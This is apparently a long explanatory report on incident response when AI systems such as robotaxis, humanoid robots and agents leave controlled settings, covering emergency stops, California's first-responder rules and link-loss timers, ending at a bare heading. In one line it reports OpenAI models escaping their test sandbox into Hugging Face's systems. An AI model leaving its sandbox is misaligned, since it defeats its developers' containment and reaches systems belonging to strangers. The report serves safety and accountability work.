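# Incident response for AI systems that leave a controlled setting: containment, recall and accountability

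## Background: what it means for an AI system to leave a controlled setting

Incident response is the organised work of noticing when a system has caused harm or come close to it, stopping the problem from spreading, repairing the damage and finding out why it happened. The term comes from computer security, where the responders usually own the machines involved, but with AI systems they often don't. Robotaxis (cars that carry passengers without a driver) share streets with people who never agreed to deal with them, and humanoid robots appear in public squares. Agents, which are AI models that take actions through software tools, often over many steps without a person approving each one, can reach computers that belong to strangers. When something goes wrong in these settings, the organisation that understands the system may be far away, and the people nearby may not know how to switch it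 off.

### Controlled settings

A controlled setting is a place or computer environment whose owner decides what the system inside can reach and affect. The plainest case is a fenced test site: the company owns the ground and chooses who comes in, and a robot that falls over lands on the company's own floor. A sandbox does the same job for software. It is an isolated computer environment in which a developer tests or trains an agent. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describes its own as "isolated virtual computers in the cloud" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), with limits on the code a model can run and on whether its actions can affect anything outside. (European law also has an "AI regulatory sandbox", which is something else: a supervised trial programme, sometimes in real streets.)

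A permitted driving area gives much weaker control than a test site. An authority decides which roads a robotaxi may use and can later change which ones are allowed. Chen (2026), in *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*, reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, from the state's freeways. But nobody controls who walks across the remaining roads, so the permit does little to limit what the car can hit. For incident response, a street inside the permitted area is therefore more like the outside world than like a test site.

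The European Union's AI Act makes roughly the same distinction. Under *Article 2*, the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a system reaches the market, but this exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which contains the Act's definitions, describes such testing as temporary and "outside a laboratory or otherwise simulated environment", with a plan that sets out where it happens, on whom and for how long. A developer testing a new robot on its own closed site is therefore subject to other laws but not to the Act, which can apply once the trial moves onto a public street.

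### Four ways out

Systems leave controlled settings in four ways:

- Someone releases the system on purpose. In July 2016 a Knightscope K5, a security robot on patrol at a shopping centre in Palo Alto, California, collided with a 16-month-old boy, according to the AI Incident Database's *Defining an "AI Incident Response"*.
- The system strays over a boundary. Waymo robotaxis drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones, as reported in CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.
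- It gets out through a failed barrier. A promotional robot rolled into a street in Perm, Russia, in 2016 after an engineer left a gate open; ten years later OpenAI models got out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.
- A person takes it out or misuses it. In October 2026 police in Cologne seized a humanoid robot that had allegedly groped a 16-year-old girl, and treated two teenagers as suspects, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Humanoid Robot Gropes Teen Girl; German Police Probe* (2026).

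How an AI system leaves its controlled setting usually determines who must answer for it first. After a deliberate release, it is the operator, the organisation or person that runs the system day to day, because the operator chose where and when the system would run. When a vehicle strays, it is more likely to be the developer, which builds the system and can change its software. If the software misreads a closed ramp, every car with the same version may do so too. When a barrier fails, whoever maintained the barrier must answer first, even if the AI worked exactly as its engineers intended.

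Responsibility is harder to assign when someone misuses a system. The person who misused it is responsible first, but the European Commission page also defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use against the intended purpose that results from human behaviour one could have expected. A developer that could have foreseen the misuse will find it hard to deny responsibility. *Article 2* exempts private people from the duties of a deployer (roughly, an operator) when they use an AI system for purely personal purposes, so the authorities have to rely mostly on criminal law and ordinary civil claims against, for example, a teenager who misuses a robot.

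### The Promobot case

As the Perm robot shows, it can be unclear how a system left its controlled setting. BBC's *Russian 'runaway robot' causes traffic jam* reports that staff at Promobot were teaching the robot to move around independently when an engineer forgot to shut a gate. It travelled about 50 metres and stopped in a busy road when its battery ran out. A traffic policeman stood guard until a man, presumably an engineer from the company, wheeled it away. Russian television said the robot was loose for about 40 minutes, while NDTV (2016), carrying a Washington Post report, said it blocked traffic for about an hour and cars swerved to avoid it. Promobot's co-founder, Oleg Kivokurtsev, described less disruption to Dormehl in *Russian robot escapes from lab, disrupts traffic, causes chaos in the streets*, mentioning a small traffic jam and one person who called the police.

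Some journalists did not believe the escape story. BGR's *That runaway Russian robot was probably a PR stunt* points out that the robot's screen was lit although its battery was supposedly dead, and that the route had kerbs, while earlier videos showed the robot only on very smooth ground. Within hours, the company had posted a polished account with photographs stripped of the data showing when and with what camera they were taken. Its earlier posts had kept that data. The company was also due to present a new version of the robot that September. The lit screen is weak evidence, since a battery too low to turn the wheels may still power a display. The missing data is harder to explain. As BGR concedes, none of this is proof, but Promobot's later record adds to the doubt. The Moscow Times (2019) reported similar doubts about a video in which a Tesla appeared to run over one of the company's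 robots and a rope seemed to trail away from the scene.

If the company did stage the Perm episode, it was a deliberate release rather than a failed barrier, and the person accountable is whoever decided to put a machine in traffic, not a forgetful engineer. The policeman in the road could not have known which it was, and for the first hour he had to do the same things either way.

### Incident, hazard and near miss

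Whether the Perm episode was an "incident" at all depends on the definition. The one used here follows the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an AI incident as an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" one of these harms:

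- injury to people or damage to their health, mental health included
- disruption of the "management and operation of critical infrastructure"
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- "harm to property, communities or the environment"

An AI hazard is defined in the same words as an AI incident, except that the event "could plausibly lead to" an incident. Perset and Aranda count near misses, which are "events that could have led to an AI incident", as hazards. A broken latch on the gate of a robot test yard is a hazard even before any robot has moved. If a robot then rolls through the gate and stops a metre short of a cyclist, that is a near miss. "Use" includes misuse, deliberate or not, so a person who steers a robot into somebody also causes an AI incident.

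Suppose a robot blocks a road for forty minutes and injures nobody. Irritation in a traffic jam hardly amounts to damage to mental health. Whether the road is critical infrastructure depends on the country and the road; a side street probably isn't, but the only road to a hospital might be. Perset and Aranda count financial harm as harm to property and set no minimum, so on a literal reading the blockage is an incident if a plumber stuck in the queue loses an hour's pay. Almost every breakdown in traffic would then be an incident, and the term "hazard" would cover very little.

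A more workable reading is that the blocked road stays a hazard until someone can identify a particular loss, such as a dented car or a patient whose condition worsened because the ambulance came late (the word "indirectly" covers the patient's harm). The label can then change hours after the robot has gone, so nobody at the roadside should wait for that change before acting.

The OECD's monitor of news reports applies the distinction between incidents and hazards loosely. OECD's *Unitree H1 Malfunction* classes a Chinese humanoid robot's violent movements during a test as an incident because they "directly endangered workers' safety". Danger is potential harm, which the OECD defines as a hazard. The robot also knocked over a computer, which would better justify the incident label if the computer broke. An AI model wrote the entry, and the OECD does not present it as its official view, but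 counts of "AI incidents" drawn from such entries will include hazards.

This distinction matters for reporting. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists the "level of risk materialization", meaning whether harm has to have happened, among seven choices that shape any reporting system. The AI Act defines "serious incident" strictly. It requires a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure, or an infringement of fundamental-rights law, so an ordinary blocked road would not qualify.

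### Who takes part

Besides the developer and the operator, a response can involve five other parties. Users ride in the system, order from it or give it tasks. Bystanders have no dealings with the system until it reaches them. They can be pedestrians and drivers near a robot, or a company whose servers an agent enters. Emergency services come to the scene of a physical accident, usually without access to the software. A regulator grants permission to operate and can withdraw it. The insurer pays claims and will want to know early what happened, because coverage may depend on it.

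The AI Act's terms differ from those in this report. Its "provider" is close to what this report calls the developer, and its "deployer" is close to what this report calls the operator. The Act uses "operator" more broadly, to cover providers, deployers, manufacturers, importers and distributors.

These parties can do very different things. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda for work on AI security, describes organisations that run AI systems disabling the affected application and coordinating with the provider. The provider can revoke access, return to an earlier version of the model that it knows to be safe, or restrict what its agents may do. Organisations hit by an AI-enabled attack may need guidance on detecting it, tracing its source and working with police or regulators. If the system is a robot in a street, the developer can correct its software remotely, but only people on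 the spot can help someone who is hurt.

### The stages of a response

Incident response has six stages. Someone detects that something is wrong. Someone decides what kind of event it is and who will act. Containment stops the incident from spreading, before anyone has removed its cause or repaired its damage. Removing the cause, which computer security calls eradication, means correcting the fault. Recovery follows containment and means moving the machine, helping the injured, repairing damage and restoring service. Learning means establishing what happened and changing something because of it. According to the AI Incident Database, a good public statement covers what happened, why, and what the organisation is doing to repair the harm and prevent a repeat. Its editors found that Knightscope's statement on the collision with the boy included little about prevention.

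Other schemes divide the work into different stages. According to *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), the older guide from NIST, the US standards institute, had four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. Its replacement, finalised by NIST (2025), has three stages, detect, respond and recover, and NIST wants lessons from each stage to inform the whole process without waiting until the end. *AIR* (2026), a framework for agents, puts recovery before eradication. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, by Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), describes China's emergency law as the model for the country's AI emergency guidelines. That law grew out of disasters and epidemics, and its third phase is "response and rescue". The computer-security schemes have no rescue stage, which is a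 gap when the AI system is a forty-kilogram robot on wheels.

An invented accident shows how the stages overlap. At 17:40 on a weekday, a delivery robot clips a cyclist on a crossing. Its bumper registers contact and it stops, because its developer chose stopping as its safe state, the condition a machine should enter when it cannot go on and in which it adds as little danger as possible. In this case stopping does add danger, because the robot is standing on the cyclist's ankle, with a bus waiting behind.

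Two people notice the accident separately. An employee of the operator sees an alert over the remote link, the network connection that people or servers use to command, advise, watch or update the robot from a distance. The employee thinks the robot has bumped a kerb. A pedestrian sees the injured ankle and calls an ambulance. For four minutes the employee, who could move the robot, doesn't know that anyone is hurt, and the pedestrian has no way to tell the operator.

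Containment requires the robot to stay still, but it has to be moved to help the injured cyclist. Helping the injured is part of recovery, but it cannot wait until containment is complete. Reversing the robot remotely may make the injury worse, and if the ambulance crew lift it instead, they need to be sure that it won't start driving while they are holding it. The operator also has sixty other robots in the city with the same software. If the software misjudges bicycles, any of them could repeat the accident, which is a reason to halt them all immediately. But several are on crossings at that moment and would stop there.

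By nine in the evening the developer has found a probable error and could send out a correction overnight. Installing it might erase the software version that caused the accident and part of the log, which is the time-stamped record of what the robot sensed, decided and did. The police and the insurer want both left untouched. The operator wants its robots working by morning because a care home is expecting breakfast from them. Copying the old software and the log before the update would satisfy everyone, but this is possible only if the developer built the robot to allow it.

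## Stopping a machine in a public place, and who may do it

The delivery robot that came to rest on the cyclist's ankle had stopped, but it wasn't safe. A machine has stopped when it no longer moves. It is powered off when its motors no longer receive energy, though its computer and radio may stay on, depending on the switch. A safe state is whichever one adds the least danger, which depends on the machine and where it is. A robotaxi at a red light has stopped with its power on, while a delivery robot whose battery dies on a hill may still be rolling.

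A bystander who shouts "switch it off!" could want any of these, and on some machines getting one means giving up another.

### The three stop categories

Engineers who build factory machines have a standard for this. IEC 60204-1, which covers the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops by what happens to the power. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*, from a maker of robot arms, and wenglor's *Stop Category*, from a sensor company, describe three categories:

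| Category | What happens | Motors afterwards | Permitted as a response to danger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | The power goes off at once and the machine runs down by itself | No power | Yes |
| 1 | The machine brakes under control, then the power goes off | No power | Yes |
| 2 | The machine brakes under control | Power stays on | No |

A Category 0 stop may be less safe than it looks, because nothing controls how the machine slows down. Schneider Electric's *What is the difference between Stop Category 0, Stop Category 1* calls it an "uncontrolled stop" for this reason. Heavy parts can coast for a while, and Schneider Electric's *Definitions*, a help page for the company's equipment, warns users to keep out of the zone of operation during that time and to make sure nobody else can get in. A fence keeps people out in a factory, but on a pavement somebody would have to hold them back.

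After a category 2 stop the motors still have power, so a fault or a stray command could set the machine moving again. That is presumably why wenglor restricts the category to changes of operating mode. *Stop and emergency stop function*, by the motor and drive maker Kollmorgen, describes an emergency stop as the fastest possible shutdown in a dangerous situation, which a single person triggers by hand. The red button therefore triggers a category 0 or category 1 stop, both of which leave the motors without power.

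### Robots that need power to stand

A two-legged robot stays upright by constantly adjusting its joints. If someone presses a button that cuts the power, the robot falls, possibly onto that person. Only a Category 2 stop, which keeps the power on, leaves it standing, but engineers are not allowed to use that category for emergency stops.

A category 1 stop offers a way round this, because the robot could kneel or sit down before losing power. But that takes time and floor space, and it works only if the balance software is working. That software may well have failed when the Unitree H1 thrashed about in its 2025 test. If the control software was causing the movements, a controlled crouch that depended on it was unlikely to work. Schneider Electric describes the controlled part of a category 1 stop on its own equipment as "not safety-relevant", so users should rely only on the power cut that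 follows for protection.

If a robot is thrashing, it is probably better to cut the power at once and accept that it will fall. Laboratory staff can prepare for the fall by hanging the robot from a frame or keeping the floor around it clear. In a public square, the fall could also injure bystanders, so whoever presses the button needs to check first who is standing next to the robot. If a child is holding its hand, it may be right to wait two seconds for someone to pull the child away, but not if the robot is already hitting people.

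Existing workplace standards for mobile robots did not deal with machines that must actively balance themselves. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is drafting a new standard for them, ISO 25785-1. According to the proposal, published by the British standards body BSI, the rules for driverless industrial trucks exclude self-balancing machines, and those for industrial robots leave out the risks of moving around. The draft covers robots with "actively controlled stability", which need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power". It aims to address all significant hazards of these robots, in both intended use and misuse that the manufacturer could reasonably foresee. ISO's public abstract describes this scope but does not specify how to stop the robots.

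The standard is still a draft. ISO (2025) listed it as a working draft in June 2025, and by June 2026 it had reached consultation as a committee draft. *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, by Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the working group, gives a three-year timeline starting in July 2025. That would put publication around mid-2028, after a vote by ISO's members.

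Even then, the standard won't apply in a public square, because ISO limits it to industrial environments, which it defines as workplaces where the public has no access or only restricted access. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction a person controls entirely, such as by remote control. A humanoid that someone steers through a crowd at a trade fair is outside the draft on both grounds. For robots in other places, ISO points to existing standards such as ISO 13482. A separate working draft, ISO/WD 25874.2, is at an earlier stage than ISO 25785-1 and sets out safety requirements common to industrial and service robots, including those that people of any age or ability might use.

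### When the stop is in someone's hand

At public shows and tests, the person in charge of a humanoid often has a remote control. On 7 September 2026, in Shaoxing, China, a humanoid kicked the remote out of its operator's hand. *Un robot fuera de control protagoniza un momento insólito durante una prueba* (2026), from the Russian state outlet RT en Español, reports that the operator dodged a second kick and was unhurt. The developers had evidently not settled on a cause, since they blamed either a fault in the control system's feedback or a badly calibrated motion sensor.

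Accounts of the setting differ too. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Kicks Remote from Engineer's Hand During China Test* (2026) describes a test of a robot that researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences had built to mimic human movements. The Austrian newspaper Heute's *KI-Roboter kickt Fernsteuerung aus Hand von Entwickler* (2026) calls it a demonstration. If it was a closed test, only staff who knew the machine were at risk when the operator lost the remote, but if there was an audience, so were people who did not know what the robot might do next.

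The kick was probably an accident of timing and position, and these reports contain no evidence that the robot was aiming at the remote. But a person who holds a stop device within reach of the machine can lose it to the movement he wants to stop. Some remote controls stop the machine when the operator lets go. This robot kicked again after the remote had left the operator's hand, so either the remote had no such function or the function was too slow.

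A grip-release stop that triggered a category 0 stop would have made the robot fall about where the operator was standing. A second stop button would help, but a button on the robot's back is of little use to someone who is dodging its legs. The simplest measure is to give another remote to a colleague who stands beyond the reach of the robot's kick or fall. This requires a second member of staff but does not depend on solving the balance problem first.

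A stop button also works only if an operator sees a reason to press it. Prada (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration*, reports that the engineers described the robot as functioning "as intended". If they were right, the robot was performing a routine in which kicking was normal, and an operator watching for faults would have seen none until the child was hurt. Keeping the child at a distance would have prevented the injury, but a faster button probably wouldn't have.

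### Cars and the minimal risk condition

In automated driving, the usual name for a safe state is "minimal risk condition". California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) recently changed its definition of the term. A December 2025 draft of the California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, which shows the old and new wording side by side, gives the earlier definition as a "low-risk operating condition" that the vehicle adopts when its system fails or when a human driver doesn't respond to a request to take over. The adopted version of *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines it as a "stable, stopped condition" whose purpose is "to reduce the risk of a crash" when a trip can't or shouldn't continue.

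The new wording is clearer, since an official can see whether a car has stopped. It is also narrower, because crashes are the only risk it mentions. A robotaxi stopped in the only open lane of a street, with its hazard lights on and everyone driving carefully around it, can fully meet the definition while blocking an ambulance that is too wide to get past.

California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company applying for a permit to describe how its car comes to a "complete controlled stop" after a failure, including, "to the extent practicable", how it moves a safe distance from the active travel lanes. The company must also explain what its staff will do once a car is in a minimal risk condition, and what happens if the communication network fails.

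"To the extent practicable" is vague, but a stricter rule could do harm. If a car always has to clear the lane, it is dangerous when it can't tell what is under or beside it. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco pulled over after a collision and dragged a pedestrian who was underneath it. But a car that always stays where it stopped will eventually block a fire engine. The blockage is worse when many cars stop together, as Waymo's did during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025.

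In a letter to developers of driverless systems on 8 July, Jonathan Morrison, administrator of the US road-safety regulator, described a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other first responders over several months (NHTSA, 2026). Some had driven straight into active emergency scenes, some had blocked ambulances and firefighters, and others had failed to recognise flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire or traffic cones. Morrison called this a "functional insufficiency", which roughly means that the system can't do something it needs to, even if no part has broken. He also rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases", and noted that human drivers who obstruct responders face fines and even jail.

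An emergency stop button would help with the car that drives into a fire scene, which should have stopped earlier. It would make things worse with the car in front of the ambulance, which has to start moving again.

The letter is good evidence that the regulator regards the problem as widespread, but it gives no counts, dates or places and names no company, so it is weak evidence of how often the problem occurs. *California Just Gave First Responders a 2-Minute Kill Switch for Robotaxis*, a post on the blog Live in the Future, cites TechCrunch in describing one such case, in which a Waymo blocked an ambulance while an Austin police officer was responding to a mass shooting. The officer reportedly spent several minutes moving the car by hand before returning to the scene.

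In its letter to autonomous vehicle developers, NHTSA asked them to focus their resources immediately on fixing interference with first responders, and promised to schedule meetings by the end of July "to hear your solutions". The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* reported the end of July as the deadline for the fix itself, which is stricter than what the letter says. The agency mentioned its enforcement powers but attached no specific penalty. Because it invited the companies to answer in meetings and requested nothing in writing, outsiders have little chance of checking what any developer promised. The letter also gives the officer in the road no new power over the car.

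### Who can give orders in California

California has given officials at the scene some of that power by law. California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1777* (2024) added sections on emergencies and traffic violations to the state's Vehicle Code. The emergency section took effect on 1 July 2026, a week before the letter. It covers vehicles that operate without a human operator inside and places the duties on the "manufacturer". This term includes a company that fits its driving system to another firm's cars, as Waymo does. The DMV's deployment rules repeat most of the figures:

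| What has to happen | Statute | DMV deployment rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company answers its emergency telephone line | Within 30 seconds | Within 30 seconds |
| Official reaches a person through the car's voice device | Within 30 seconds | Within 30 seconds |
| Company directs its fleet to leave or avoid an area | Within two minutes | Within two minutes |
| Company gives officials what they need to send such orders | Within 30 business days of their notice | Within 30 business days of their notice |
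| Company passes a notice of noncompliance to the DMV | Within 72 hours of issue, unless the DMV sets another period | Within 72 hours of receipt, or 24 if the officer marks it for priority review |

The law requires someone to answer the call within thirty seconds but sets no deadline for getting the car out of the way. The person who answers must have what the statute calls "situational awareness" of the vehicles, so a call centre that only takes messages would not be enough. That person must also be able to "immobilize" the car, let the official move it, or make it move as the official directs.

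Because the list uses "or", a company could, on a literal reading, comply by offering only one of the three. If it offered only immobilisation, that wouldn't help an officer whose ambulance can't get through. The law's purpose suggests a different reading, since the legislature is very unlikely to have wanted a hotline that can only keep a car where it is blocking the road. It is safer for a company to provide all three. Even then, the staff member's role may limit the help an officer can get. The California DMV distinguishes a remote driver, who can steer and brake the car in real time, from a remote assistant, who can give it information or a new goal but doesn't drive it. If the car's software can't find a way past the fire hoses, advice from an assistant may not be enough.

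When a car has an override system that lets a person on the spot move it, the manufacturer must give police and firefighters access to the system and train them to use it. This part of the statute doesn't mention paramedics, although they count as first responders and may use the telephone line. An ambulance crew that arrives before the police can therefore call the company, but has no express right to use the override.

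Ordinary bystanders have no right to give the car orders. This is reasonable, since anyone who could stop a robotaxi by asking could also trap its passengers. But the law gives bystanders an indirect route, because the officials it empowers include emergency dispatchers. A pedestrian who sees a car standing on someone's foot can call the emergency number, and the dispatcher can call the company. In the hypothetical accident with the delivery robot, a dispatcher with a direct line to the operator would have connected the pedestrian with the employee, though this law covers road vehicles and might not apply to a small robot.

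The two-minute rule concerns whole areas. An official can send an "emergency geofencing message" that directs autonomous vehicles to leave or avoid a place, identified by address, intersection or coordinates. The message must include an initial duration, which the official can extend. The official can send it by any usual means of communication and doesn't need to involve the DMV.

The statute requires the manufacturer to "issue direction to its fleet" within two minutes, so a car could still be inside the zone ten minutes later without the company having missed this deadline. KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets* and Live in the Future both overstate this duty as clearing vehicles from the zone within two minutes.

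The California DMV's earlier draft went further, defining an avoidance area as one where operating autonomous vehicles "is prohibited" until the public agency allowed travel to resume. Commenters objected that this went beyond the statute, and the department agreed and changed the text, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*. Its press release, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), still uses stronger language, stating that vehicles inside a zone "must exit", that no others may enter, and that violations may lead to permit restrictions or suspension. If a company sent the direction on time but its cars stayed in the zone, the wording of the statute and the regulation would support the company, at least on whether it met the deadline.

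There is a practical case for the weaker rule. On the evening of 4 July 2026, according to Live in the Future, roughly a dozen Waymo cars stood for hours in heavy traffic near the Golden Gate Bridge, some until their batteries ran out. Nobody had sent a geofencing message, and one would probably have achieved little, because human-driven cars surrounded them. A deadline for leaving would have punished the company for a traffic jam. But the current rule does little for a fire chief who needs to know when the street will be empty. Requiring the company to report within a few minutes which cars are stuck, and where, would help her more than either version, because she could then send a tow truck or choose another street.

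### Notices of noncompliance

A California police officer who sees a driverless car run a red light has no driver to ticket, but under AB 1777 the officer can now issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". The notice identifies the alleged violation, the date, time and place, and the number plate. The law delayed this power until the state's Department of Motor Vehicles issued regulations, which allowed officers to start using it on 1 July 2026.

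The notice doesn't stop the vehicle. It doesn't create a presumption that the vehicle is unsafe, the manufacturer may contest it, and the statute sets no fine. ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* quotes the Carnegie Mellon engineer Phil Koopman, who thinks a ticket for several hundred dollars wouldn't mean much to a big company. He sees some merit in the argument that keeping a record of violations is enough to make a company behave, and adds that what happens afterwards is what matters.

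If the officer pulls the car over, he leaves the notice with the registration and insurance papers or hands it to a company representative who comes to the scene. The company's 72-hour deadline starts when it receives the notice, but it's unclear when that happens if the notice is left in an empty car. If the officer doesn't pull the car over, he has 72 hours to send copies to the company and the DMV. If the driving seemed dangerous, he can mark the notice for priority review, which shortens the company's deadline to 24 hours but leaves his at 72. The DMV might therefore not hear about a car that nearly hit a pedestrian until three days later.

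An officer who thinks a car will repeat its behaviour in ten minutes needs the telephone line to have that car immobilised. The officer can also use a geofencing message to keep a company's cars away from one place. Only the DMV can take the whole fleet off the road, by suspending the company's permit.

### The robot that Cologne police seized

California's rules are written for companies with a permit and a staffed telephone line, and a teenager with a humanoid robot has neither. ABC News' *Police confiscate robot that groped 16-year-old girl* (2026), which carries an Associated Press report on the Cologne case, identifies the two suspects as the robot's presumed owner, aged 16, and a 19-year-old companion. Both allegedly filmed and streamed the scene with their own commentary. Neither faced charges at that point. Christoph Bermel, a police spokesman, called the case "new territory for us".

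It is less clear than the headlines suggest who was controlling the robot. The Associated Press report opens with a robot "controlled by two young men", but later says investigators were still examining whether someone had programmed the movements in advance or was controlling them live. CBS News' *Robot allegedly used to grope teen girl seized by German police* (2026) reported that deliberate control was still an open question on 14 October. Videos online show the two men escorting the robot towards a group of women, and one of them repeatedly shouting at it and pulling it backwards after it makes sexual gestures. He may have been trying to stop a machine that had surprised him, but given the commentary and laughter around them, it could just as well have been part of an act.

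Where the evidence is depends on how the robot came to make the gestures. If someone programmed them beforehand, the robot may hold a dated file, and whoever wrote it had time to think. If someone steered the robot live, the commands may have come from a phone, and it matters who was holding it at the time. In either case a person chose the behaviour. If the robot did something that neither of the two people with it had asked for, investigators would need the manufacturer's help to show that, and the two would still have to explain why they kept walking it up to strangers.

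The robot no longer needed stopping when officers arrived. They found it, about 120 centimetres tall, in the boot of a car near a fast-food restaurant, and took it as evidence along with both suspects' phones. A stop button would have left the robot and the phones with the suspects, who could have switched the robot on again the next evening. Seizure prevented that and gave investigators the chance to examine the robot's software and any log it keeps. By taking the phones, officers may also have secured both the controls and the film.

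Seizure came too late, though, to help a woman who was on the street while the robot was hugging strangers. A way to halt it on the spot would have helped her, but the only one visible in the videos was a man gripping the robot from behind.

Seizing one robot makes sense when the problem is the people who own it. If the fault were in the manufacturer's software, seizing one would leave every other robot of the same model on the street. If a seized robot has its own mobile connection and someone switches it on to examine it, an update from the manufacturer or a command from the owner's account could change the software or overwrite the log. Police therefore have to cut the robot's connection as well, preferably before anyone turns it on.

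## Remotely disabling a network link

Disconnecting a robot in police storage poses little risk, because its motors are off and nobody depends on it. For a machine in traffic, the effect depends on what the connection was for. If someone was steering the machine remotely, disconnecting it leaves it without a driver, but if the connection carried only software updates, the machine may keep running normally for weeks.

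### The four jobs of a link

The most demanding job is that of the remote driver, who controls the car directly. Brettin, Braun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* that the usual engineering definition of remote driving doesn't require the car to have any self-driving ability.

Most robotaxi companies use the link for advice from remote assistants instead. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), a Waymo car sends a request for help when it is unsure and usually proceeds once it has an answer. Some companies also allow remote driving. Tesla's remote staff can take over a car and drive it at up to 10 miles (16 km) per hour, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), which collects answers from seven US companies. All seven assured the senator that their cars would not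 follow dangerous advice. His office doubts this because federal investigators found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus after relying on wrong information from a remote assistant.

The link also carries monitoring data and software updates:

| Job | What travels over the link | What a cut takes away |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct control | Video to a person, steering and braking commands back | The driver, so the machine has to stop by itself |
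| Advice | A question from the machine, an answer from a person | Help with situations the machine can't judge; it drives on until it meets one |
| Monitoring | Position, camera pictures, alarms, calls from passengers | The operator's knowledge of where the machine is and whether anyone is hurt |
| Software updates | New software, maps and driving restrictions | Corrections, so the machine keeps the faults it has |

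Often one mobile connection does all of these jobs, so cutting it ends them all. The operator can then no longer send a stop command, so disabling the link stops the machine only if it is built to stop by itself when it loses the connection. Where the design allows it, an operator can block only the commands and keep the monitoring, so that somebody still sees what the machine does next.

### The heartbeat timer

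A dead link can't carry a message to announce that it is dead. Engineers get round this with a heartbeat timer, which works as follows:

1. The control station sends the machine a short signal at fixed intervals, for example ten times a second.
2. The machine checks that the signal is genuine and recent.
3. Each valid signal resets a countdown inside the machine.
4. If the countdown reaches zero, the machine goes into its safe state without waiting for a command.
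5. When the signal returns, the machine stays put until a person has checked its surroundings and restarted it.

Some designs leave out the last step, which is risky because by then someone may be standing in front of the machine or trying to lift it. The recency check matters too, because without it a steady stream of signals that are all two seconds old would keep resetting the countdown while the remote driver steered by an equally old picture of the street.

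A remotely driven car going 50 km/h that holds its speed until the countdown ends travels 13.9 metres for each second of the countdown. It then needs about another 12 metres to stop if it brakes hard (at 8 metres per second squared), or 32 metres if it brakes gently (at 3).

| Time limit | Distance before braking starts | Total with hard braking | Total with gentle braking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
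| 0.3 seconds | 4 m | 16 m | 36 m |
| 1 second | 14 m | 26 m | 46 m |
| 3 seconds | 42 m | 54 m | 74 m |
| 10 seconds | 139 m | 151 m | 171 m |

Nobody is steering during any of this. With a ten-second limit, the car could go through a pedestrian crossing and on to the next junction before it began to brake.

Ordinary mobile connections will trip a very short limit. May Mobility, one of the companies that answered Markey, gave a normal one-way delay of 100 to 140 milliseconds and a worst case of 500. Suppose a car receives a signal every 0.1 seconds and the delay jumps from 0.14 to 0.5 seconds and stays there. The gap between two arrivals is then 0.46 seconds, and a car with a 0.3-second limit brakes although the link is still working. If this happened once an hour to each of a hundred cars, the fleet would make a hundred needless stops an hour. A one-second limit would prevent all of them,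 but a car would travel ten metres further before braking when the link did fail.

Needless stops can injure people. Brettin and colleagues simulated what happens when a remotely driven car loses its connection and brakes to a standstill in front of a human driver. They took starting positions and speeds from drone recordings of real traffic on a straight city road, and modelled the human driver in two ways. Any immediate, substantial braking to a standstill led to high collision rates. The driver behind gets no warning, because a lost connection isn't visible the way a red light or a child on the road is. The simulated cars could only brake, not swerve, so the results probably overstate the risk on wide roads, but they seem about right for narrow streets with parked cars.

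If a remotely driven car brakes gently when its link fails, the driver behind has more time to react, but the car travels further with nobody steering. Researchers in Munich have proposed a "free corridor", in which the remote driver sees the path the car would follow if the link failed and has to keep it clear. Brettin and colleagues object that this may not be possible on a winding street or at roadworks, and that someone hidden behind a van can still step into the corridor.

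Germany's regulation on remote driving, the Bundesministerium für Verkehr's *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (2025), defines *Fahrtverzug* as the distance in metres that a car travels without control because of transmission delay. At 50 km/h and a delay of 250 milliseconds, that is 3.5 metres, even when the link is working normally. If the radio connection breaks, the car must put itself into a minimal risk state, as the law firm Bird & Bird's *Germany* explains. The regulation defines this state as a standstill with hazard lights on, in as safe a place as possible. Bird & Bird's *Teleoperated driving* summarises objections to an earlier draft, which apparently required only that the car stand still. The adopted definition is better, but a car without self-driving software can hardly find a safe place to stop after losing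 its connection to the remote driver.

A self-driving car can keep driving without a link that it uses only for advice, so its timer can be much longer. Its sensors still detect the road, and it can finish crossing a junction, find a parking space or continue to its destination, none of which is possible if it is made to stop immediately.

### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

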